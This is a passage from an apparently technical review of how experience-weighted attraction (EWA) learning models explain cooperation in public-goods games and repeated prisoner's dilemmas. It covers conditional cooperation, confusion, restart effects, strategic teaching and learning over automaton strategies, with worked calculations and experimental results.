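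Generous players might also keep contributing for longer when their contributions do more good. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of this idea and several kinds of inequality aversion, and influence predicted the decline better than any of them. However, they had data only on average contributions, and they did not examine the size of the stakes. Stakes alone can produce a group-size effect, as in the Isaac and Walker treatments.

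### When other people's payoffs are visible

Influence mattered less in games where players saw their groupmates' earnings. EWA can explain this if players treat a groupmate's payoff as what they would have earned by making the same choice.

Players who judged contributing by comparing their earnings with a groupmate's would overestimate its cost. Suppose Ana gives 10 tokens and a groupmate gives nothing. The groupmate earns 10 more than Ana does. If Ana had also given nothing, she would have earned only 6 more at r = 0.4, because her return from the project would have been 4 lower. The comparison makes each token contributed appear to cost a full token, whatever the group size or r, so contributions should fall quickly even where learning from one's own payoffs is hard.

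At r = 1.6, comparing her earnings with her groupmate's would mislead Ana. He still earns 10 more than she does, but she would have earned 6 less by copying him. Nax and colleagues found that at this r, more information could make people less likely to play the best option. They suggest that players may have misunderstood the game or cared about their relative earnings. Copying is another possible explanation.

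Games with r above 1 also help test the utility function. In ten such games, people started by contributing only 66 percent of their tokens on average, although neither selfishness nor altruism gives any reason to hold back. With Janssen and Ahn's utility function and r = 1.6, a player would keep her tokens only if her weight on others' earnings were below −0.6. Confusion seems a more plausible explanation than such strong spite.

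### Separating payoffs from other people's choices

The black box removes the social side of the game, so people might behave differently there for many reasons. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, kept the ordinary game and changed only the feedback. Their 616 participants all read the full rules and played nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens and r = 0.4.

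| Feedback after each round | Groups | Change per round, percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | −1.1 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | −1.9 | 36% |
| Own payoff | 40 | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | −3.4 | 65% |

This is a problem for plain EWA at any δ. Players who knew the rules could calculate the same received and foregone payoffs from any of the last three kinds of feedback, so EWA predicts the same decline in all three. At δ = 1 it predicts that decline without feedback too, since these players also knew that each token they contributed cost them 0.6.

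The model does better if we assume that players take into account only the payoffs shown on the screen. With a low δ, contributions should then fall mainly in the last two rows, as they did. But δ alone can't express this assumption, because it sets the weight on foregone payoffs relative to received ones, and players in the second row had to calculate both. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that people who had payoff information in another competitive game also cooperated less in the long run.

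The result for social information is less certain. Showing people others' contributions did not significantly speed up the decline compared with showing them nothing, and Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect negligible. But their confidence interval includes an extra decline of up to 2.2 points per round, nearly as large as the average decline in the 237 published games.

People also played one round with computers that chose at random before the main game, and another after it. In the first of these rounds, 82 percent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 percent of the endowment, even though nobody else could benefit. Contributions to real people began only slightly higher, at 47 to 49 percent in the main treatments. If the same confusion causes both, a modeller who explains first-round contributions by a concern for others will greatly overestimate that concern.

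In a survey at the end, 54 percent of players said they had mainly wanted to make money for themselves, and 28 percent said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes. Only 25 percent knew that the contribution that earns a player the most money doesn't depend on what others give.

### The case for conditional cooperation

Fischbacher and Gächter reached nearly the opposite conclusion by measuring people's preferences directly. Each of their 140 participants filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The tables could determine real payments, so people had a reason to answer honestly. By this measure, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. Another 12 percent gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, and the remaining 10 percent fitted no category.

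The average table came close to a straight line:

contribution = 0.96 + 0.43 × others' average

The slope is below 1, so people only partly match what they expect from others. If the group starts at 8 tokens each and everyone expects the last round's average again, contributions fall to 4.4, then 2.8, and settle near 1.7. This decline can happen without free riders or any learning about payoffs.

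Real players changed their expectations gradually. A person's new belief was about 0.42 times what the others had just given plus 0.57 times her old belief. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players with these beliefs and each participant's own table, average contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. When the simulated players instead contributed exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at 8. People therefore became more pessimistic because contributions fell, rather than the reverse.

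The close fit slightly overstates the simulation's accuracy, because the simulation used weights estimated from the same ten rounds. The estimated weights were 0.24 for a person's table and 0.67 for her belief. People gave more than their tables implied, especially early on.

In EWA's terms, these are belief learners with δ = 1, κ = 0 and φ of about 0.58, and their utility can't be purely selfish. Janssen and Ahn's utility function can produce the decline if players make random errors. Without errors, the best reply is always to give nothing, give everything or match the average exactly. For the conditional cooperator described earlier, with r = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, giving one token less than the average lowers utility by only 0.1, while giving one more lowers it by 0.9, so most errors are on the low side. With λ = 1 and 20 tokens, a player who expects the others to average 10 gives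 about 6.5, and contributions in a group of such players fall towards very low levels.

The same falling curve can therefore come from a selfish player with a low δ or from a social one with δ = 1.

### Were the players confused?

Fischbacher and Gächter did not start the experiment until every player had answered ten control questions correctly. Burton-Chellew and Guérin gave players two attempts at each question and then showed them the answer, which may have left more of them confused.

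Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This did not significantly change their conditional contributions, their beliefs or what they gave in the repeated game. If people had a low δ because they failed to work out foregone payoffs, explaining the incentives should have made contributions fall faster.

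In 2024 Wang and colleagues likewise argued that confusion can't explain cooperation. They used a quiz that people had to pass before playing, and afterwards only 2.5 to 4 percent misunderstood the game. Two critical letters followed, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024), by Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, and *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024), by Fosgaard and Wengström. A compulsory quiz can remove the confusion it is supposed to measure, so the low figure is weak evidence about confusion in experiments without one. The study does suggest that cooperation can survive once people understand the payoffs.

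Other evidence makes it hard to dismiss conditional cooperation as a mistake. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) varied the incentives and found that conditional cooperators matched others only when doing so made the group better off overall. Confused people are unlikely to be so selective. The result favours a utility function in which people follow a social norm and counts against simple inequality aversion. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2012) compared a limited-information game with the standard one and concluded that simple learning can't generate the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

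People who gave less than their groupmates often give more in the next round, but this isn't necessarily conditional cooperation. A figure published with *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* shows the same pattern among 288 people who received no information about their groupmates. Unusually low contributions tend to rise anyway, just as unusually high ones tend to fall. Fischbacher and Gächter's tables avoid this problem because they don't rely on changes between rounds.

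The preferences that the tables measure may change during play. Fischbacher and Gächter found similar tables before and after ten rounds. But Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found that conditional cooperation weakened with experience, so changing beliefs alone could not explain the decline in contributions. If they are right, anyone who fits an EWA model with a fixed social utility will mistake some changes in preferences for learning.

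### Can EWA produce a restart?

In 1988 the economist James Andreoni ran a public-goods game to its end and then unexpectedly restarted it, and contributions recovered. Fischbacher and Gächter cite this as evidence against a pure learning explanation, since people who had learned that free riding earns more should still have known it after the restart.

EWA has no term for a restart, so announcing one does not change the gap between a player's attractions. If a player with δ = 1, κ = 0, φ = 0.9, N(0) = 1 and r = 0.4 starts with equal attractions, then after ten rounds the attraction of giving 20 tokens is 11.4 below that of giving nothing, both before and after the announcement.

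Whether forgetting during the break raises contributions depends on κ. Suppose the player loses half her past experience. With averaged payoffs, the experience weight N halves, but the average stays the same, and so do her choices. With summed payoffs, the gap shrinks from 78 to 39. If she can give only 20 tokens or nothing and λ = 0.05, her probability of giving rises from 2 to 12 percent. Forgetting can therefore produce a recovery in EWA, but only if κ is above 0 and the modeller adds a burst of forgetting during the break. Resetting the attractions to their starting values would also produce a recovery, at any κ.

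Self-tuning EWA doesn't produce that burst, because its change detector responds to what other players do, and their behavior hasn't changed when the restart is announced.

*The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic* (Burton-Chellew, 2022) provides evidence against both repairs. The recovery disappeared when groupmates couldn't see one another's contributions, although forgetting or a reset should have worked just as well then. The result fits Janssen and Ahn's signalling bonus better, because a player has no reason to signal when nobody can see her. But people also contributed more after a restart when they knew that their groupmates were computers programmed to replicate human decisions. Burton-Chellew attributes the whole effect to self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. If so, EWA needs a term for influencing others but no altruism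 in the utility.

Restarts also happen outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The borrowers took out loans in groups, usually of five, and a group that didn't repay in full lost access to further credit. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of each payment made on time fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month during a loan and rose by 4.2 points when the next loan began. After each restart, this share declined faster than before.

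Sabin and colleagues argue that learning can't be the main cause, because the same people faced much the same rules for years. The comparison with public-goods experiments isn't exact, because repaying could be in a borrower's own interest if the loan depended on her share, and staff reminded the groups of their duties before each new loan. Still, the accelerating decline is difficult to explain with EWA. With fixed parameters and little initial experience, its learning slows down or settles at a constant pace. People might relearn a lesson faster than they first learned it, but EWA has no mechanism for that either. In interviews, borrowers said group members had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying", which suggests that their motivation changed, whereas EWA holds the utility of each outcome fixed.

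## Fixed partners and changing partners in the prisoner's dilemma

In a public-goods group, players usually see only the others' total contribution. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner, each player sees exactly what the other did and can respond in the next round. People rely heavily on this ability to respond, but plain EWA cannot represent it. As before, uncited calculations follow from the models' equations.

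### Cooperation that grows

Erev and Roth describe an experiment from *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 1965 book by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah. People played the following game 300 times with the same partner. They saw the result after every round and didn't know how many rounds there would be.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| Defect | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

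In rounds 51 to 100, players cooperated about 30 percent of the time. Cooperation then grew, and in the last 50 rounds it was above 50 percent.

Exploiting a partner earns ten times as much as cooperating with them, and being exploited loses 10. But against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperating for n rounds earns n, while defecting from the start earns 10 in the first round and loses 1 in each of the other n − 1 rounds. Cooperating therefore earns more in any game of six rounds or longer.

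In a master's thesis at the Technion in 2000, H. Danieli repeated the experiment on computers, with participants in groups of four. In one condition, each group split into two fixed pairs, and people cooperated 65 percent of the time in the last 50 rounds. In the other, the computer reshuffled the pairs after every round, and people cooperated 15 percent of the time over the same rounds.

The payoffs and the number of rounds were the same in both conditions. Players in the rematching condition still met repeatedly, since with four players any two of them meet in about 100 of the 300 rounds. But rematching broke the link between a move and the reply to it, because a player who answered a defection by defecting in the next round faced the person responsible only one time in three. Erev and Roth give no sample sizes for Danieli's conditions, so the precision of the two percentages is hard to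 judge, but the 50-point gap between them is large enough that a learning model should account for it.

### Why EWA over single moves can't explain it

When Ana and Ben both cooperate in this game, EWA reinforces Ana's cooperation with 1 and her unchosen defection with 10δ. Cooperation therefore stays more attractive only if δ is below 0.1. This is the general condition for stable cooperation, applied to this game's payoffs. Typical estimates of δ are around 0.5, and Janssen and Ahn's estimates for public-goods games were higher.

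That explanation applies to pairs who already cooperate. It is harder to explain how Rapoport and Chammah's pairs reached that point from a cooperation rate of about 30 percent. The next table shows how far each outcome pushes Ana towards cooperating, before the division by N, and how often each outcome occurs if both players independently cooperate 30 percent of the time.

| What happened | Share of rounds | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
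|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9% | 1 | −4 | −9 |
| Ana cooperates, Ben defects | 21% | −10 | −9.5 | −9 |
| Ana defects, Ben cooperates | 21% | −10 | −9.5 | −9 |
| Both defect | 49% | 1 | −4 | −9 |
| Average push | | −3.6 | −6.3 | −9 |

The average push is towards defection at every δ, including those below 0.1.

Whether EWA can sustain cooperation in this game depends on where the modeller sets the zero point for payoffs. If we first subtract the lowest payoff so that none are negative, as Camerer and colleagues do, the payoffs become 20, 11, 9 and 0, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.1 to 0.55. That puts some of the usual estimates on the cooperative side. Even with this subtraction, EWA can't explain the growth of cooperation. The average push at 30 percent cooperation lies between −7.6 and −9, depending on δ, and at δ = 0.5 it turns positive only when both players already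 cooperate more than 95 percent of the time.

Every entry in the last column of the table is −9. Defecting earns Ana exactly 9 more than cooperating whatever Ben does, so at δ = 1 his moves don't affect her choices, just as other people's contributions don't affect a player's choices in a linear public-goods game. EWA therefore predicts no difference between Danieli's two conditions for belief learners.

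### Can matching matter without the player noticing it?

At lower values of δ, it is less obvious whether the matching affects play. The equations have no term for who Ana's partner is or whether she will meet him again. But in a fixed pair, her move changes what Ben learns, which affects his later moves against her, so the matching could influence play even though she doesn't take it into account.

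The effect is easiest to see at δ = 0 and φ = 0, where a player reacts only to her own payoff in the last round. With the original payoffs, she tends to repeat a move after a gain and switch after a loss. After mutual cooperation, both players tend to cooperate again. After mutual defection, each has lost 1 and both tend to switch to cooperating. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector defects again and the cooperator switches to defecting. Both then defect, after which they can start cooperating again.

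Simulated players using this rule cooperate often. With λ = 1.5, fixed pairs cooperate in 63 percent of rounds, close to Danieli's 65 percent. But in groups of four with new pairs each round, the simulated players cooperate in 54 percent of rounds, compared with 15 percent for Danieli's participants. The simulated pairs also settle too quickly, reaching their final level within about five rounds, whereas Rapoport and Chammah's pairs were still at about 30 percent after fifty. The cooperation depends entirely on the zero point, because once the lowest payoff is subtracted, mutual defection counts as a gain of 9 and players repeat it.

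So plain EWA can produce some difference between fixed and changing partners. In this example the gap is 9 percentage points, compared with 50 in Danieli's experiment.

### Erev and Roth's diagnosis

According to Erev and Roth, simple learning models fail here because they lack foresight and therefore predict that cooperation falls over time. Cooperation did end up low in Danieli's rematched groups, and Erev and Roth conclude that teaching and reciprocation quickly become less important as the number of players grows.

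Cooperation can develop even in a large population if people keep the same partner for a few rounds. In one condition of an experiment by Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Roth, people played games that they knew would last ten rounds, and changed partners between games. As they played more games, they learned to cooperate with high probability in the first few rounds and with low probability in the last ones.

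That pattern is a second problem for EWA when it is applied to single moves. A player finishes one ten-round game amid defections, then starts the next by cooperating. Nothing in EWA produces this jump in cooperation, either here or in restarted public-goods games.

Caring about a partner's earnings can help a cooperating pair keep cooperating, but it doesn't explain how most pairs would start. Suppose that in Janssen and Ahn's utility function, Ana gives Ben's payoff a weight of 0.6 when she is ahead of him and none when she is behind. Exploiting him is then worth −2 to her and mutual cooperation is worth 1, so she would rather return his cooperation. But she loses 10 if she cooperates and he defects, so cooperating is her better choice only if she expects him to cooperate at least 75 percent of the time. If she expects him to cooperate 30 percent of the time, she defects.

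How well EWA does also depends on the payoffs. Arifovic, McKelvey and Pevnitskaya (2006), in *An initial implementation of the Turing tournament*, looked for the algorithms that most closely simulate human play. Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues (2002), in *Learning Strategies*, summarise related simulations in which the same three researchers compared fictitious play, reinforcement learning and EWA with 24 human pairs playing 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 8, 2 and 1. In more than half of the pairs, both players averaged close to 8, so they must have cooperated nearly all the time. Fictitious play went straight to mutual defection, and most of the reinforcement learners ended up near it.

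In that game the temptation to defect is only 1, and EWA can sustain cooperation at any δ below 0.89. At δ = 0.5 the average push favours cooperation once both players cooperate more than 63 percent of the time, a much lower threshold than 95 percent. The simulations used parameter values from earlier studies, and Hanaki and colleagues note that recalibrated models might do better. Rapoport and Chammah's game is therefore the more damaging case, since no choice of δ makes the average push favour cooperation at the level where their players started.

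### Adding tit-for-tat

In a 2001 chapter, Erev and Roth kept reinforcement learning but, as Hanaki and colleagues describe it, let the players learn to choose tit-for-tat as well as cooperation or defection. Adding this option significantly improved the model's predictions.

If players stick with a plan for ten rounds before judging it, two tit-for-tat players each earn 1 per round. Someone who always defects averages only 0.1 against tit-for-tat, because nine rounds of mutual defection nearly cancel the 10 earned in the first round. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat averages −1.9 and defecting averages −1. Tit-for-tat is therefore the better plan if more than half of the possible partners use it. If players stick with a plan for 50 rounds, just over 9 percent is enough, because the loss from being exploited in the first round stays the same while the gains from cooperation grow with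 each round.

When partners change, a player using tit-for-tat copies the last partner's move, but usually against someone else. A defector therefore usually avoids retaliation for his own defection, and tit-for-tat loses most of its advantage. This is why the repair correctly predicts the direction of Danieli's result.

Hanaki and colleagues object that the choice of tit-for-tat is arbitrary. Players could enter the laboratory with many other strategies in mind, and Erev and Roth's model doesn't explain why tit-for-tat gets a positive starting weight and these others get none. One way to answer this objection is to model learning among a larger set of strategies.

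### Players who teach

In *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (2000; journal version 2002), Camerer, Ho and Chong kept the same options but changed the assumptions about the players. Some players in their model are ordinary EWA learners. Others are "sophisticated", meaning they know that EWA learners exist and forecast what those learners will do. The model adds three parameters to describe the sophisticated players.

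| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The share of players who are sophisticated |
| α′ | The share that sophisticated players believe to be sophisticated |
| ε | The weight on payoffs one round further ahead, from 0 (only the current round matters) to 1 (later rounds count fully) |

Let Eₖ be the probability that an EWA learner chooses move k in the coming round, and Sₖ the probability that a sophisticated player does. A sophisticated player's forecast of her partner is

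Fₖ = α′ × Sₖ + (1 − α′) × Eₖ

and her attraction to option j is the payoff she expects from it:

Aⱼ = the sum of Fₖ × πⱼ(k) over all moves k

The logit rule then turns these attractions into choice probabilities. Because Sₖ depends on what sophisticated players expect of one another, the modeller has to solve for all the probabilities together.

If α and α′ are both 1, everyone is sophisticated and everyone knows it. The model then becomes a quantal response equilibrium, in which people make errors, make them less often when the errors reduce their payoffs more, and correctly anticipate others' errors. If α is 0, the model is ordinary EWA.

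Forecasting one round ahead does nothing for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever forecast a sophisticated player makes in Rapoport and Chammah's game, defecting earns her 9 more. She has a reason to cooperate only if she also considers later rounds, and this is where ε comes in. A farsighted player values option j at

Vⱼ = uⱼ + the highest possible value of (ε × u₁ + ε² × u₂ + …)

where uⱼ is the payoff she expects from j in the current round, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs she expects in the rounds after it. These later payoffs depend on her own future moves, so she looks for the best plan. They also depend on j, because the EWA learners will update their attractions after seeing it. Camerer and colleagues call this strategic teaching. A teacher accepts a loss now if it changes the learners' later choices by enough to repay her.

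The idea resembles Janssen and Ahn's signalling bonus, but that bonus fades on a fixed schedule, whereas a teacher stops when she predicts that teaching will no longer benefit her.

Matching affects how much a teacher gains from teaching. With a fixed partner, she gets all the benefit. In Danieli's rematched groups, she would meet her pupil again in only a third of the later rounds, and the other two players would get the rest of the benefit.

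### The repeated trust game

Camerer and colleagues tested teaching in a lending game from earlier experiments by Camerer and Keith Weigelt. One borrower meets eight lenders, one per round. Each lender decides whether to make a loan, and if the lender does, the borrower decides whether to repay it.

| Outcome | Lender earns | Borrower earns |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 |
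| Loan, not repaid | −100 | 150 |

For some borrowers, the experimenters changed the payoffs so that defaulting earned nothing. This gave those borrowers a financial reason to repay, but lenders couldn't tell them from the others. A lender who cares only about money should lend if she thinks the chance of repayment is above 79 percent.

An ordinary borrower gives up 90 each time he repays. He earns 570 if he repays seven times and defaults on the last loan, but only 220 if he defaults at once and never gets another loan. The incentive to repay weakens near the end. In round seven, his only reason to repay is to get the last loan, which earns him 150 instead of 10. Repaying must then raise his chance of getting that loan by at least 64 percentage points if ε = 1, and by at least 80 if ε = 0.8. Teaching therefore predicts honesty early in the series and defaults towards the end.

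The standard theory of reputation predicts much the same for a different reason. In that theory, lenders work out the probability that the borrower is honest, and ordinary borrowers repay so that lenders will mistake them for honest ones. In the teaching model, lenders needn't reason about types of borrower, because lending becomes more attractive to them as they see loans repaid.

Camerer and colleagues compared the two accounts, adding quantal response errors to the reputation theory to make the test fair, and found that the teaching model predicted behaviour better. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) reported a later, larger test, with 28 sessions of eight-round games and 25,000 observations. Besides trust games, it included entry games, in which the long-run player may want a reputation for aggression. The study measured the shares of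 honest and aggressive players beforehand, in one-shot games, so the modellers could not adjust these shares to improve the fit. The teaching model fitted "modestly better" than quantal response equilibrium, and both predicted far better than chance.

Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005), in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, revised the model and again used 28 sessions of trust and entry games. They estimated that most long-run players, those in the borrower's position, were sophisticated, and that short-run players became more sophisticated with experience. Their model fitted much better than standard equilibrium models, though those models are special cases of it.

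The modest margin in the 2002 test is the more informative figure because it shows that two theories with different psychology predict nearly the same choices. These games are therefore a weak test of whether people teach. Players in the 2002 study also reported their beliefs about what others would do. These beliefs were extremely accurate but correlated only weakly with the beliefs implied by the model, so players evidently forecast each other by some other method.

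The repair adds α, α′ and ε to ordinary EWA, raising the number of parameters from five to at least eight. Chong and colleagues kept the number down by making the learners follow self-tuning EWA, which has one parameter. Different values of the new parameters can also explain the same decision. In round seven of the trust game, a borrower's decision depends on ε multiplied by the effect he expects repayment to have. A borrower who defaults may care little about the future, or he may care about it but doubt that repaying will impress the last lender. Only his decisions in other rounds can help distinguish these explanations.

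### Would teaching work in a prisoner's dilemma?

None of these estimates comes from prisoner's-dilemma data. Camerer and colleagues used beauty contests and trust games, and the later studies used trust and entry games. Whether the change to the model also works in the prisoner's dilemma depends on what the player being taught learns from the other player's choices.

In the trust game, a borrower can teach any EWA learner to lend by repaying her. When a loan is repaid, the lender credits lending with 40 and not lending with 10δ, so lending gains by between 30 and 40, whatever her δ. She learns to do what the borrower wants because lending to a borrower who repays is also good for her.

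In Rapoport and Chammah's game, a teacher who cooperates teaches Ben to defect. With δ = 0.5, mutual cooperation shifts his attractions 4 towards defecting, and defecting while the teacher cooperates shifts them 9.5 towards defecting. With κ = 0 and λ = 0.1, once his attractions settle, Ben cooperates 32 percent of the time against a teacher who always cooperates and 36 percent against one who always defects. The cooperating teacher loses 6.5 per round on average, while the defecting teacher gains 2.9. Subtracting the lowest payoff before updating changes Ben's cooperation rates to 26 and 32 percent, which is no better for the cooperating teacher.

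Under summed payoffs (κ = 1) and with the lowest payoff subtracted, a pair who already cooperate could keep cooperating at δ = 0.5. Even then, a farsighted teacher would exploit an EWA partner such as Ben. With φ = 0.9 and λ = 1, Ben's attraction to cooperating settles at 10 above his attraction to defecting. One defection by the teacher cuts this gap to 4.5, but Ben is still 99 percent likely to cooperate in the next round. The teacher gains 9 from the defection and loses almost nothing.

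So a teacher's foresight isn't enough to bring about cooperation. The partner must also reciprocate, or be learning whether reciprocating earns higher payoffs. A learner who scores single moves by their payoffs mostly responds to cooperation by defecting. Strategic teaching explains why people behave differently towards a partner they will meet again, but to account for Danieli's 65 percent it needs learners more like those in Erev and Roth's 2001 model.

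People still learn from payoffs in the repeated game, even when they look ahead. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth added random noise to the payoffs while letting players see each other's past moves perfectly. The noise made players in the repeated game substantially less able to learn to cooperate. When players met a new opponent each time, it raised cooperation by slowing the decline. A player who reasoned from the moves and the expected payoffs would have had little reason to react to the noise, but a player who learned from the payoffs received would. In a fixed pair, one player's slow learning also slows the other's because, as Erev and Roth point out, cooperating earns less while the partner is still slow to learn it.

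## Learning among whole strategies instead of single moves

A player who uses tit-for-tat may switch between cooperating and defecting many times without having learned anything, because the switches are part of her strategy. One way to repair EWA is therefore to let players learn about whole strategies. After using tit-for-tat for a while, the player compares what she earned with what she would have earned using other repeated-game strategies, and adjusts how likely she is to use each one next. Camerer and Ho themselves noted in 1999 that single moves aren't always the most natural thing for players to learn about.

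EWA's equations need almost no change to cover whole strategies, but the foregone payoffs that go into them are hard to find. Calculations without a named source follow from the models' equations.

### The inference problem

After a single round, Ana sees Ben's move and can look up what her other move would have earned her. After several rounds, she has seen Ben's moves but not the strategy behind them. To know what another strategy would have earned her, she must know how Ben would have replied to moves she never made.

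Suppose Ana defects four times in a row, and Ben cooperates in round one and defects in the other three. He may be playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects forever. If Ana had gone back to cooperating, Ben would have cooperated one round later under tit-for-tat but kept defecting under grim trigger. Because she never did, she can't tell which strategy he is using. Hanaki and colleagues recount that the economists McKelvey and Palfrey called this step from histories of play to beliefs about strategies an inference problem.

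Peaceful play doesn't help either. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation equally well.

### Strategies as small machines

Ana also needs a list of strategies to choose from, and the full list is far too long to use. A strategy specifies a move after every possible history. In a four-round game, a player can face 85 histories, counting the empty one at the start, so there are 2⁸⁵ strategies.

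Hanaki and colleagues cut the list down by admitting only strategies that a very simple automaton can carry out. An automaton is a machine with a few internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. With at most two states, there are 26 different strategies. Two of them always cooperate or always defect. Four others start by cooperating, continue until the partner defects, and then enter a defecting state. They differ only in how they leave it:

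| Strategy | In the defecting state, if the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Returns to cooperating | Keeps defecting |
| Grim trigger | Keeps defecting | Keeps defecting |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Keeps defecting | Returns to cooperating |
| Punish once | Returns to cooperating | Returns to cooperating |

### From a history to foregone payoffs

In *A generalized approach to belief learning in repeated games*, Ioannou and Romero (2014) proposed a way around the inference problem. A companion paper, *Learning with repeated-game strategies* (2014), explains how it works with self-tuning EWA and one- and two-state automata.

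1. For each strategy Ben might be using, Ana counts the most recent rounds it can explain. The count is the longest run of rounds, ending with the latest one, in which Ben's moves match what the strategy would have done had it started at the beginning of that run.
2. She divides each count by the sum of all the counts. The result is her belief that Ben is using that strategy.
3. For each strategy of her own, she works out its average payoff against every strategy Ben might be using, continuing from the state that the history has left Ben's strategy in. Weighting these payoffs by her beliefs gives the expected foregone payoff.
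4. She updates her attractions and chooses a strategy for the next block of rounds.

The next table applies this to the four rounds in which Ana always defected. Ana considers only four strategies for Ben, which keeps the table short. The last column shows her average payoff per round if she now played tit-for-tat for four rounds, with possible payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Ben's strategy | Rounds it explains | Ana's belief | Her payoff from tit-for-tat |
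|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0% | 3.00 |
| Always defect | 3 | 27% | 0.75 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 | 36% | 2.50 |
| Grim trigger | 4 | 36% | 0.75 |

Always defecting gets a fair share of the belief even though Ben cooperated in round one, because the count ignores anything before the run that fits. (For automata, a footnote in the companion paper also requires that the history leave the strategy in its starting state. The examples here use the main definition.)

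Given Ana's beliefs about Ben's strategy, tit-for-tat would have earned her an expected 1.39 per round, less than the 2 she earned by defecting. Self-tuning EWA counts a foregone payoff only if it is at least as high as the received one, so she gives tit-for-tat no credit. She would have credited it if she had been at least 71 percent sure that Ben was a tit-for-tat player, but she could learn this only by cooperating, which she is unwilling to try.

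### Blocks that shrink with surprise

It takes several rounds to judge a strategy, so Ana keeps hers for a block of rounds of random length. In each round the block ends with probability 1/P, where P is the expected block length. After each round, P falls by

(1/P) × |average payoff so far − payoff she expected| / (highest − lowest payoff in the game)

A strategy that does much better or worse than expected therefore gets a shorter trial. The formula can shorten blocks but never lengthen them. Ana and Ben also end their blocks at different times, so either may change strategy during the other's trial.

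The change detector behind the decay φ now responds to shifts in Ana's beliefs about Ben's strategy, which makes it less sensitive. If she divides her belief equally among four strategies after the first block, and equally among four different ones after the second, her φ drops only to 0.94. In the single-move version, φ drops to 0.75 when Ben switches moves in round two. The drop is smaller here because Ana was never sure which strategy Ben was using.

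### Why cooperation can now last

Self-tuning EWA always pushes players towards defection when they learn over single moves. The calculation changes when a player considers the payoff a *policy* of defecting would have earned.

Suppose Ana and Ben have cooperated for ten rounds. Five of the 26 automata fit all ten of Ben's moves: always cooperate and the four in the first table. Eight more fit only his last move, and the rest fit none. Ana assigns a probability of 17 percent to each of the five. If she defected for ten rounds, she would earn an average of 5 per round against always cooperate, 3 against win-stay, lose-shift or punish once, and 1.4 against tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Including the eight less likely strategies, always defecting would earn her an expected 2.7 per round. This is less than the 3 she earned by cooperating, so the foregone payoff gets a weight of zero. When she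 learned among single moves, the foregone payoff was the temptation payoff of 5, which got a weight of one.

In this example, Ana doesn't care about Ben or plan to influence him. She thinks it fairly likely that he would retaliate, which lowers the payoff she believes she is missing.

### The test on human data

Ioannou and Romero built their method into three learning models: self-tuning EWA, a weighted-beliefs model based on Cheung and Friedman's, and a model called Inertia, Sampling and Weighting. They compared the models' predictions with human play in four games with two moves per player: the prisoner's dilemma; battle of the sexes, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes; stag hunt, in which cooperating gives the highest payoff if the partner also cooperates; and chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way.

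All three models came substantially closer to the human data when players learned about strategies instead of single moves. Self-tuning EWA over strategies did best, and it captured the most common outcomes in all four games. Each learning model appears in both forms, so the improvement comes from adding strategies, together with the beliefs and blocks they require. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, the single-move version of self-tuning EWA was easy to improve on.

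The companion paper describes how Ioannou and Romero set λ using experimental data from Mathevet and Romero, whose participants knew that each round had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another. They took each pair's average payoffs over the last ten rounds, rounded them, and compared how often each combination occurred among people and among simulated players. The distance between the two sets of frequencies ranges from 0, a perfect match, to √2, the largest possible mismatch. If 80 percent of human pairs ended up cooperating and 20 percent defecting, while every simulated pair cooperated, the distance would be 0.28.

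This measure is demanding in one way, because the simulated players have to reach cooperation on their own. But it compares only where pairs end up. A pair of tit-for-tat players and a pair of grim-trigger players earn the same payoffs if they cooperate throughout, so a good match can't show which strategies people used. Ioannou and Romero chose one λ for all four games, which limits the model's flexibility, but a match on the data used to choose λ is weaker evidence than a match on new data.

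### What the simulated players learned

The companion paper also simulates the fitted model over very long runs to find which strategies become most common. In each game, 1,000 simulated pairs played until their payoffs settled. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid 3 and mutual defection paid 2, grim trigger was the most frequent strategy at the end. This is a result about the model, and nobody has observed it in people playing for that long.

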